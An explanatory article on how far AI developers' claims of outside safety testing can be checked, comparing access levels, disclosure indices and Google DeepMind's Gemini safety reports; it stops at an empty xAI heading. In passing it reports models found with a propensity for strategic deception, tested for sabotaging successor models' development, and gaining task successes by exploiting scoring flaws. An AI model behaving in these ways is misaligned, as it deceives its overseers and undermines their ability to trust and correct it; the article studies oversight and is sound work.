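# How credible are AI safety testing claims that do not name the tester or the method?

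## What does it mean to say that an AI model was tested by a third party?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities before release. For example, they check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. Many of these companies also have outsiders do part of the testing, and say so publicly. Such a statement, an outside-testing claim, may refer to a few days of automated questions or several weeks of work by specialists with deep access to the model. Readers can tell which only if the developer publishes the details, which it may not do.

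### The system card

Most claims of outside testing appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. The format grew out of the "model card", which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) places the model card among several documentation formats of those years, including datasheets for training data. Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the software around it. In practice the two names overlap, according to the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of outside scrutiny of AI companies.

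System cards became the main public record of safety testing largely because there was no alternative. Outside testers usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and neither regulators nor the public can normally see the terms. Some testers publish their own reports, but Brundage and colleagues found that results reach the public most often through system cards and related company publications. The developer writes these, so readers usually get the company's account of the tester's work. Developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and to disclose selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this weakness, even though it argues for better cards.

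### Who counts as a third party

Researchers classify testers by how independent they are of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls testing first-party when the developer does it, second-party when contractors do it, and third-party when it is independent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines third parties strictly, as testers with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

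Much of what companies call third-party testing would fail that standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers payment to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. It also states that assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, but that payment never depends on the result and outside laboratories apply their own methods. A paid tester may therefore design the whole test itself or just run the developer's script. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, accepts money from some companies to cover its costs and refuses it from others. By its published principles, it discloses the funding either way and keeps control of its methods and how its reports are written.

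Developers use "third-party evaluator" broadly to mean any outside organisation or person that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. It is a separate question whether each evaluator is independent, meaning free from the developer in payment, choice of method and publication.

Some third-party testers are government institutes, of which the best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten members with an interest in such work, from Kenya to the European Union. Government institutes have no product to sell and can bring national-security expertise that private testers lack, an advantage that UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* stresses. But developers have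 mostly taken part in testing voluntarily, so even these institutes have generally depended on a company's goodwill for access to a model before release.

### Running new tests and reviewing old ones

Outsiders can assess a model without running any tests themselves. Besides independent tests, OpenAI describes "methodology reviews", in which outsiders assess how the company measured a risk. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Its own staff ran the retraining experiments because few outside organisations have the equipment. The outside assessors read the methods and results over several weeks and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted.

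OpenAI also uses a third arrangement, expert probing. For two products in 2025, it invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model and score how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert. The specialists gave their judgments in structured surveys, which OpenAI used as one input to its own assessment.

A deeper kind of review has existed since March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The review examined the company's internal controls more than any model it sells. Most outside evaluators still do narrower work, testing a version of the model over a remote connection before launch.

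New tests also vary in depth. In its first year, UK AISI sorted its work into three tiers. Automated question sets took a few days, while expert attacks on the model and studies with human volunteers could take several weeks. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone. A developer could truthfully describe any of these tests as "external testing".

### What the evaluator had to work with

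Access means what an evaluator received: the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, any internal data, and the time and number of queries allowed. The usual terms for access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. That is enough to run a set of exam questions or to try, by hand, to talk the model into misbehaving. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator access to the whole system, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The evaluator can then calculate an attack instead of guessing at one, study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or train the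 model further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers background information such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal results.

Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Testing time is also short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limits like these raise the chance of a false negative, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

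Researchers define access labels differently. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators value being able to read it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues allow black-box access to include this reasoning, whereas Brundage and colleagues count access to it as grey-box. A developer that reports "grey-box access" therefore still needs to explain what that access included.

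Whether a test is black-box or white-box is a separate matter from which safeguards are active. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then add filters around the finished model to block dangerous questions or answers. An evaluator may work with both safeguards in place, with the filters off, or with a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. Safeguards are often switched off deliberately. After two outside testers had incidents during hacking tests, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that such set-ups measure underlying capability and do not show how a model ordinarily behaves in public use.

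### One task, two results

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much a test result can depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a task in which the model has to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools commercial DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio tried it on two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship. The version intended for launch refused outright. The helpful-only version set a new high score, and on the large majority of attempts it found a known, though impractical, way past one commercial screening algorithm. OpenAI had disabled its biological content filters for the assessment, so the refusal presumably came from the model's training.

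Tests of the same model with its safeguards on and off can give different results that are both correct, because they measure different things. A test with safeguards on estimates what users of the public product will encounter, while a test with them off shows what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two results together affect what a developer should do. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled service but should not let people download it. If a model has no dangerous abilities but refuses badly, it may be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model. Someone who sees only one of the two results cannot tell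 which situation applies. Meta announced in 2024 that it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users of its Llama 3.1 model, but Bowen and colleagues could not work out whether it had tested the model with safeguards on or off.

A comparison can also make a model look less safe than it is. In April 2026 an early version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful biology prompts than its predecessor had, but the predecessor's result included the effect of filters that were off for the new test. SecureBio declined to draw a clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts in public use.

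The test method can change the result substantially, even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which performance improved by up to 59% when the model could process and produce ten times as much text. It also cites METR's estimate of the longest task GPT-5.4 could complete at a set level of reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate was initially about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after METR's reviewers discounted successes that the model had gained by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

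### Four assertions in one sentence

A claim that a third party tested a model usually combines assertions about whether testing took place, how the evaluator did it, what the evaluator found, and what the findings imply for the model's safety. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is a useful example because it separates these four parts. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. It used named question sets and multi-step computer tasks with the biological filters off, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. The newer version scored 52% on a test of practical virology, above every human expert who had taken it, and rewording a request could sometimes weaken its refusals. On safety, SecureBio was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user, because it had not systematically tried to break them.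 It also judged that the model's potential to help expert actors remained a serious concern.

The last step, concluding that the model is safe, is the weakest. UK AISI wrote in its first year that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and the April report did not certify safety either. The evaluator also doesn't usually draw this conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which third parties can complement and support. When a developer writes that outsiders tested a model and that the model is safe to release, the claim about safety is normally the developer's own judgment, whatever the outsiders found.

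### What goes missing, and what makes a claim checkable

Developers often publish a test's conclusion but leave out much of the information behind it. The omissions that most weaken the claim are who did the testing, what they tested, and what access they had.

If a claim does not name the evaluator, nobody outside the developer can ask the evaluator a question, look up its record or judge its independence. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, and they single out Google DeepMind as a company that frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors. If the developer does not say what the evaluator tested, readers can mistake a clean result on hacking for a clean result on everything. If it does not say what access the evaluator had, readers cannot tell a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that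 has the ability but refused to show it. This is one reason Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and the methods.

Suppose a developer writes:

> Independent experts tested the model for biological risks before launch and found no serious concerns.

Another developer, equally invented, writes:

> From 2 to 13 March, the Calder Institute gave its 300-question virology test to a helpful-only copy of the launch model with content filters off. The copy scored 38%, compared with 45% for practising virologists.

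If the first sentence were false, it is hard to say who could show it, because no reader knows who the experts were. Two consultants who spent an afternoon with an early version would be enough to make it true, and "serious" has no fixed meaning. The second sentence is a checkable claim, one specific enough that an identifiable person or record could show it to be false. The institute's staff know whether they ran the test, and the logs contain the dates, the version and the score.

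Whether a claim can be checked does not determine whether it is true, so the vague sentence may still be accurate. The specific sentence also does not establish the fourth assertion, because a score of 38% does not settle whether anyone should release the model. Naming the evaluator does not guarantee that they are free to speak, either. OpenAI's published sample contract terms treat the evaluator's work product and the agreement itself as confidential, and require written approval before the evaluator publishes. If an evaluator bound by those terms disagreed with the company's account of their tests on an unreleased model, they would need the company's permission to publish the results that contradicted it.

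## How often is outside testing claimed without naming the tester, the tests or the access?

Several research groups have recorded what AI companies disclosed about outside testing in their safety documents. They covered different companies and counted different things, so their results can't be combined into one figure. In the most relevant count, two of the five developers that reported outside testing in late 2025 left the testers unnamed. By mid-2026, none of four did, though part of that change came from how companies answered a questionnaire. Details of the testers' access are scarcer, and an older survey found them in only seven of 20 reports.

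### Eight developers in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its November 2025 comparison, it took one leading model from each of eight developers and recorded whether outsiders had tested it before release, who the testers were and on what terms they worked. The institute used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

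Five of the eight developers reported outside testing, and three of those named at least one tester. OpenAI named nine and Anthropic two. The Chinese company Z.ai named one, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which reports to the country's industry ministry. Google DeepMind and xAI, the developer of Grok, reported outside testing without naming the testers. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of outside testing.

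Some of these claims may never have appeared in a system card. The institute cites only the questionnaire for xAI and Z.ai, but for Google it also cites a published technical report. Excluding the questionnaire leaves three claims, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one of them does not name the tester.

Developers that named a tester did not always describe the test. Z.ai said only that the academy had evaluated "general safety issues". Google and xAI did not name their testers but told the institute what kind of access they had and roughly how long they had it, while the entry for Anthropic gives no testing period. How often developers leave out testers' names is therefore a poor guide to how often they leave out access details.

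### Nine developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, including Mistral, a new addition, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Four of the nine reported outside testing of their flagship model, and all four named at least one tester. Google DeepMind, which had named no testers in the previous edition, listed Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Meta went from no mention of outside testing to naming eight organisations. Z.ai said it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. The entry for xAI reads "Not specified in the system card."

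The number of unnamed claims had fallen from two to zero, but it isn't clear that either company had begun naming testers in its own documents. xAI's 2025 claim had come only from the questionnaire, so it dropped out of the count when it did not return the questionnaire for the first time since the index began. Google gave its three names in its questionnaire answers, but the institute's summary of Google's own reports on the model mentions only "third-party evaluators". If that summary is complete, someone who reads Google's reports still can't tell who the testers were. Meta's change is better documented, since its published safety report summarises Apollo Research's findings.

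Z.ai's reversal is harder to interpret. The institute had asked about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, and a Chinese developer might reasonably be unsure whether a state body qualifies. The printed questionnaire still listed the 2025 models, including GLM-4.6, which Z.ai had earlier said the academy evaluated, but the institute's grading sheet applies the new answer to a later model, GLM-5. Z.ai may have skipped outside testing for GLM-5, or it may have changed its account of GLM-4.6.

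The institute also looked for outside reviews of the developers' own tests and found none mentioned for the nine flagship models. Because it considered only flagships, it would not have counted OpenAI's earlier methodology review for gpt-oss. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume official reports are truthful.

### How the denominator changes the rate

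The same entries produce several rates, depending on which developers go into the denominator and whether questionnaire answers count.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with an unnamed claim, out of all developers | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |
| Developers with an unnamed claim, out of those that reported outside testing | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| The same, without questionnaire answers | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
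| Developers with no named tester, whether or not they reported testing | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The 2026 figure that excludes questionnaire answers assumes that Google's reports name no testers, as the institute's summary suggests. If so, the improvement since 2025 is small and comes from Meta, which now names testers.

In 2025, 40% of the developers that claimed outside testing did not name the tester. This is the useful figure for a reader assessing such a claim. As a share of all eight developers, the figure is 25%, but this makes the industry look more open than it was because it includes three companies that did not mention outside testing. A buyer or a regulator may care more about how many leading models have any identifiable outside tester. By that measure, a company that does not mention outside testing counts the same as one that does not name its tester, and little changed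 between the two editions.

All of these rates are based on very few companies. With five claims, one developer changing its practice moves the rate by 20 percentage points. The reading of one ambiguous entry can change the rate as much. If "Not specified in the system card" means that xAI mentioned outside testing without giving details, the 2026 rate among developers that reported testing is one in five instead of zero.

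### What counts as one claim

Counting by developer understates how often testers go unnamed, because a company that names one tester passes even if it leaves others unnamed. OpenAI's 2026 entry names five organisations that tested GPT-5.5, but also mentions unnamed "external red-teamers" who worked on its cybersecurity safeguards. Google wrote that it had worked with a group of external experts "including" the three it named, so there may have been more. If a developer had to name every tester it mentions to pass, the 2026 failure rate would rise from zero to at least one in four, and to two in four if Google's wording counts against it.

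Some scorers do insist on complete lists. In the *Google Transparency Report*, part of a yearly scoring exercise by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scorers refused Google a point on a different topic, how it acquires training data, partly because the words "for example" left it unclear whether Google's description was exhaustive.

A count by document would separate what a developer publishes in a system card from its answers to a questionnaire, and would show whether the developer treats all its models alike. A count by sentence would be more detailed, because one system card can contain a named test for biological risk and an unnamed one for hacking, and only a sentence count would record both. But it would give a developer with ten sentences about outside testing ten times the weight of a developer with one, so a company that wrote at length could dominate the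 result.

### Twenty reports from 2023 to 2025

An older survey, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), scored each of 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. Developers wrote 13 of the reports and outside evaluators wrote seven. For each item, a report received 2 points for a comprehensive description, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for leaving it out. The scores measured only how fully a report covered each item, so a report on a badly run test could still earn full marks.

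The reports scored highest on stating the evaluation's limitations, with an average of 1.30. They also scored fairly well on describing what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They scored lower on identifying the auditors (0.75) and describing their access (0.35). The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the evaluators and whether they had conflicts of interest.

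Seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, a category that includes access to the model, computing power and time. All seven scored 1, so no report described access comprehensively. Three reports gave any detail on integrity, and these mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human comparison scores rather than with the main evaluators.

These averages are now mainly of historical interest because the reports cover older models such as Llama 3 and OpenAI's o1. A high identity score also does not mean that a report named its testers. Staufer and colleagues defined identity as the evaluators' expertise and background, and they allowed reports to give background in anonymous, aggregated form to protect privacy. A report could score well by stating that its testers were virologists with long experience of safety evaluations and saying something about their perspectives.

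Naming the evaluator did not by itself earn any points for identity. Apollo Research and UK AISI each published a report on their own work that scored 0, although any reader could see which organisation was responsible. Developers' reports described the evaluators better on this measure. Their published scores average 0.85, compared with 0.57 for reports by the outside evaluators themselves.

Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest overall score of any report, averaging 1.44 across all nine items, and it received the full 2 points for identity. Brundage and colleagues singled out Google DeepMind for frequently leaving its assessors unnamed. The two findings are compatible because a report could earn full points for identity without naming its testers, so the score doesn't show whether Google identified the testers of Gemini 1.5.

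Google's four reports in the survey had overall averages of 0.56, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.44, so an assessment of the company's reporting depends heavily on which report is used. The two on Gemma 2, a smaller model that anyone can download, both scored 0 for identity. The Gemini 1.5 paper alone would give a much better impression of Google's reporting than the Gemma 2 documents alone.

### Missing details of tests and access

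The 2026 safety index has newer information on access, though for fewer companies. All four developers that reported outside testing named at least the broad risk areas the testers covered. Three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, stated the highest level of access any tester received. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind stated the longest testing period. Most of these details came from the questionnaire, so the system cards themselves probably omit them more often.

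The most detailed comparison of what developers report about the tests themselves covers only chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses a published checklist called STREAM, which includes the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. No item on the checklist concerns who ran the test. The comparison also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies with human volunteers, both of which outsiders often carry out. It therefore cannot show how often testers go unnamed, but it shows how much of the method is missing even when a developer publishes a score.

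Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, and none stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report's best result was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports probably had larger gaps.

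One of their examples shows how a score can mislead readers when the developer doesn't explain enough about the method. All three companies used versions of SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better at solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a format with one correct answer per question, but it did not explain how this might affect the result. SecureBio later tested both models with a harder format, in which they had to give every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that hid the difference.

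### Wider samples

Beyond the best-known chatbots, the usual problem is that developers publish nothing about outside testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents, products that can carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct it, though only four sent substantive comments. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents, and found documented third-party testing for three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

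That leaves four agents somewhere in between, presumably including Google's Gemini app. According to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry, Google stated that "external raters" help look for problems in the app but did not name them. If Gemini is one of the four, at least one of the seven agents with any information on outside testing (about 14%) had a claim that did not name the tester. That is about 3% of all 30 agents.

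The index also covers HubSpot, which sells business software. A firm called PacketLabs tested the security of HubSpot's agents, but the researchers found no published method or results. Counting only the claims that don't name a tester would miss this case.

The figure of 23 out of 30 refers to outside tests of the agents, not of the underlying models. Almost all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the 23 products may still run on tested models. The researchers wanted tests of the agents themselves because an outside test of a model would not show how it behaves once a product gives it tools and permission to act. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no internal safety results either.

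*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how often testers go unnamed. It scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, two of which concern outside evaluators. One is for disclosing which external entities evaluated the model before release, and the other is for disclosing which parties the company contracted to evaluate the model's risks. The researchers concluded that only some companies let third parties assess their models before release. But as these points are worded, a company could miss either one by commissioning no test or by withholding the tester's name, and the score doesn't distinguish between these very different failures.

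Like the Future of Life Institute, Wan and colleagues let companies report on themselves. Seven of the 13 did, and the researchers collected the information on the other six. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the effort those companies put in. A high score may therefore reflect a company's willingness to answer researchers as well as what it tells its customers.

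None of these studies measured how often claims of outside testing omit the tester, the test or the access. Measuring this would require collecting every claim of outside testing from a defined set of system cards and checking each one for the three details separately. The count would still miss any outside test that a developer commissioned but never mentioned.

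## What do developers that leave their testers unnamed say about the testing?

Google DeepMind and xAI were the two developers that left their testers unnamed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. Both state in their safety documents which risks the testers examined. Google also summarises what the testers found, including some unfavourable results, but xAI's card for Grok 4.20 contains no results from outside testers. Neither that card nor Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes what access the testers had, although both companies had told the institute what access testers had to earlier models.

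### Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro

The fullest example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It covers five areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; and misalignment (the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). In each area, Google has set "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of these levels and was acceptable to release.

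Google wrote that it works with "a set of specialist independent groups", which it chooses for their expertise and their experience of testing models. When discussing particular risks, it calls them "third party evaluator(s)". Because of the bracketed "s", readers can't tell whether one organisation or several did the work. Google describes six sets of outside tests, counting chemical and biological risks separately from radiological and nuclear ones. Two organisations could have carried out all six, or several could have worked on each.

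Google has described its testers in much the same words since the first Gemini model in 2023, but it used to say more about their access. In its Gemini 1.5 paper, Google said that outside groups had black-box access to a February 2024 version for a number of weeks. They could use a chat window or connect their own software, and could turn the safety filters down or off. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google gives none of these details and doesn't say whether anyone received a helpful-only model.

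### What the testers found

For chemical and biological risks, the outside evaluators worked through scenarios in which someone tries to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it might save technically trained users time. For people with less training, it was minimally useful and sometimes made things worse, because its answers lacked detail and added little to public information. Google does not report how many scenarios the evaluators tried or how they judged the answers. If the filters were on, they may explain some of the missing detail.

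For radiological and nuclear risks, Google mentions only "a series of evaluations". The testers rated the model's potential for malicious use as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, which run from minimal to catastrophic. Google does not define the grades. It says the model's answers were not complete or practical enough to help an attacker significantly.

The hacking tests loosely followed two standard catalogues of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain. Gemini 3 Pro completed some tasks faster than people did, including basic reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The testers also found that the model did better on easy tasks than on hard ones, which would be true of almost any model. Google does not report the number of tasks, the success rate, or who the human comparison group was.

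Google describes its own hacking tests in far more detail than the outside tests. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 longer simulated attacks. Google allowed it 75 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. Google also disclosed that the model had found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 challenges, and explained why it counted them anyway. A reader could dispute that decision because Google disclosed it, but the summary of the outside tests has too little detail to assess in the same way.

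The only figure Google gives for its harmful manipulation testing is the number of prompts. The testers sent the model about 75,000, on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. They used their own automated classifier, which subject experts had validated, to find overtly harmful answers. Google calls the overall rate of such answers "low" but does not state it. A company could call either 0.1% or 1% low, which would mean about 75 or 750 harmful answers.

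In the tests on automated AI research, the testers checked whether the model could sabotage the development of its successors while working as a researcher inside the company. It was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. The testers thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way on its own.

The most worrying result from the outside testers concerns misalignment. They put the model in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception or sabotage, and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google does not describe the circumstances or say how often the model deceived. Its own experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour when the model acts as an agent, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the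 model was poor at stealth and at situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them.

Google published this unfavourable result, so a company that withholds its testers' names does not necessarily withhold their negative findings. But a reader who wants to know whether the "limited circumstances" resemble ordinary use can ask only Google.

In its discussion of safeguards, Google also says that internal and external teams continually try to break the model's protections, and that it uses their feedback to improve the protections. It reports no results from the external teams on how well the protections held.

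### Whether the outside tests support Google's own

Google says the outside findings on weapons, hacking and AI research are consistent with its internal evaluations. Such agreement is good evidence when both sides measured the same thing. They may have done so for chemical and biological risks, where Google's own experts also worked through attack scenarios.

For AI research, the comparison is harder to follow. RE-Bench, the internal test that Google reports in that part of the document, measures how well a model performs research engineering tasks, while the outside evaluators tested sabotage. A weak RE-Bench score is consistent with weak sabotage skills but doesn't confirm them.

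The manipulation tests also measured different things. Google ran a study with 610 people to test whether talking with the model changed their beliefs or behaviour more than reading flashcards did. The outside testers counted harmful answers. Google called the outside results "a useful complement" to its own, which is a fairer description. It did not claim consistency for the finding on deception.

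Google's staff made all these comparisons. They reviewed the outside findings, used them to help decide whether the model had reached a critical capability level, and concluded that the findings confirmed "the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. The testers may well agree, but readers have only Google's summary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, credited Google with releasing safety results alongside the model this time, but did not understand why it had not named the testing institutions.

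Google calls the testing independent because the outside groups defined their own methods. Independence also depends on who paid the groups and whether they may publish, which the report does not cover.

### A "similar earlier version"

The outsiders tested what Google calls a "similar earlier version" of the model, not the version it released. Google does not date or otherwise identify this earlier version. It justifies relying on these tests by saying that its own evaluations found no material change in capability in the final version.

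This argument is reasonable for tests of ability, such as the hacking tasks, but weaker for the tests of deception and extremist content, which measured how the model tends to behave. Further training can make a model more or less willing to deceive without making it noticeably more capable, so stable capability scores don't show that the released version behaves like the one the outsiders tested.

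### The names Google does give

Google named one outside organisation that ran a study, Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the study, a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. The trial compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, in a scenario involving a biological threat. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

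Google acknowledges that the trial used an earlier model and calls the preliminary results a useful signal. Yet its overview of the weapons tests lists the trial among the results that "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would significantly help an attacker. The trial was very unlikely to show such evidence because it did not include Gemini 3 Pro. Google gives no figures from the trial, though readers can ask Panoplia for them.

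Google's report also mentions some outsiders that did not test the model. It names SecureBio because Google used SecureBio's virology test, but Google's staff ran the test. An unnamed "third party" helped Google develop its hacking challenges, which Google also ran itself. Someone skimming the report could easily mistake either mention for evidence of further outside testing.

Google names its partners in some projects. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its smaller models, a Gemini Flash Lite, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The test questions stay in an encrypted environment so that developers can't later use them to improve a model's score. In the same announcement, Google described its wider group of testers only by type: specialised research laboratories, civil society organisations and national AI safety and security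 institutes.

### Access without names: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's disclosures about Gemini 2.5 Pro, released earlier in 2025, show that a company can describe testers' access without naming the testers. At first Google did not describe the access or name anyone. In April it told Fortune (2025) that the model had been through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which does not reveal whether outsiders took part. PauseAI, a campaign group that later accused Google of breaking its transparency commitments, compiled a timeline of what followed. Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute was involved. Its first model card, on 16 April, did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers", without saying who they were.

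By November, Google had provided much more information. According to the Future of Life Institute, which used Google's technical report and questionnaire answers, the testers included civil society and commercial organisations. They worked on autonomous systems, hacking, weapons and risks to society. The most access any of them received was black-box access with the safety filters off, and the longest continuous access lasted between three and five weeks. They could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to agreed limits. Google paid them for their time and let them choose their own methods.

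These figures describe the best access that any tester received. One organisation may have had filters off for a few days while another had five weeks with filters on, and the figures would be the same as if a single organisation had five weeks with filters off. They also leave out how many organisations took part, so a reader can't work out what access a typical tester had.

The entry also shows how much control Google had over the results. The testers gave Google their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's own experts then reviewed the model's answers, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports. If Google followed the same procedure for Gemini 3 Pro, its own staff may have assigned the "moderate" grade for radiological and nuclear misuse, although Google attributes the grade to the testers.

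Google called the version the outsiders tested "Preview 05-06". If the label stands for 6 May, this version appeared after Google had added outside testers to the model card and after the public could use an earlier preview. The card would then refer to tests of another version, or to tests of this one before its release. Either way, testing this version "pre-deployment" did not mean testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public had access to any version of it.

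### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) does not mention outside testing. Google states that it carried out a full evaluation of the new model and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more details. It also mentions testing by "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team", but those could be other teams within Google.

The reference leads to outside tests of an early version of the previous model. The change of model matters most for deception, because Google had discounted the outside finding on Gemini 3 Pro partly on the grounds that the model had poor situational awareness. That reason is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved. Its results on other challenges were uneven, its stealth had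 not improved, and Google judged that it remained below the level that would trigger an alert. Google reported no new outside test of deception.

Google named three testers in its 2026 questionnaire answers, but none of them appears in the Gemini 3 Pro report or the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

Google gave outside testing more prominence in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its table of contents lists a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing" and sections with the same title for weapons, hacking and manipulation, each about a page long. A separate section covers work with "other third parties", which suggests that Google now distinguishes its testers from other outside partners. The headings do not show whether Google names the testers or describes their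 access.

Google also said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. That identifies who received the model, but not whether a government body tested it or what any test found.

On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for two other Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon. Outsiders may have tested Carbon and Neon, but the page had no cards where readers could check.

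### xAI's questionnaire and its model cards

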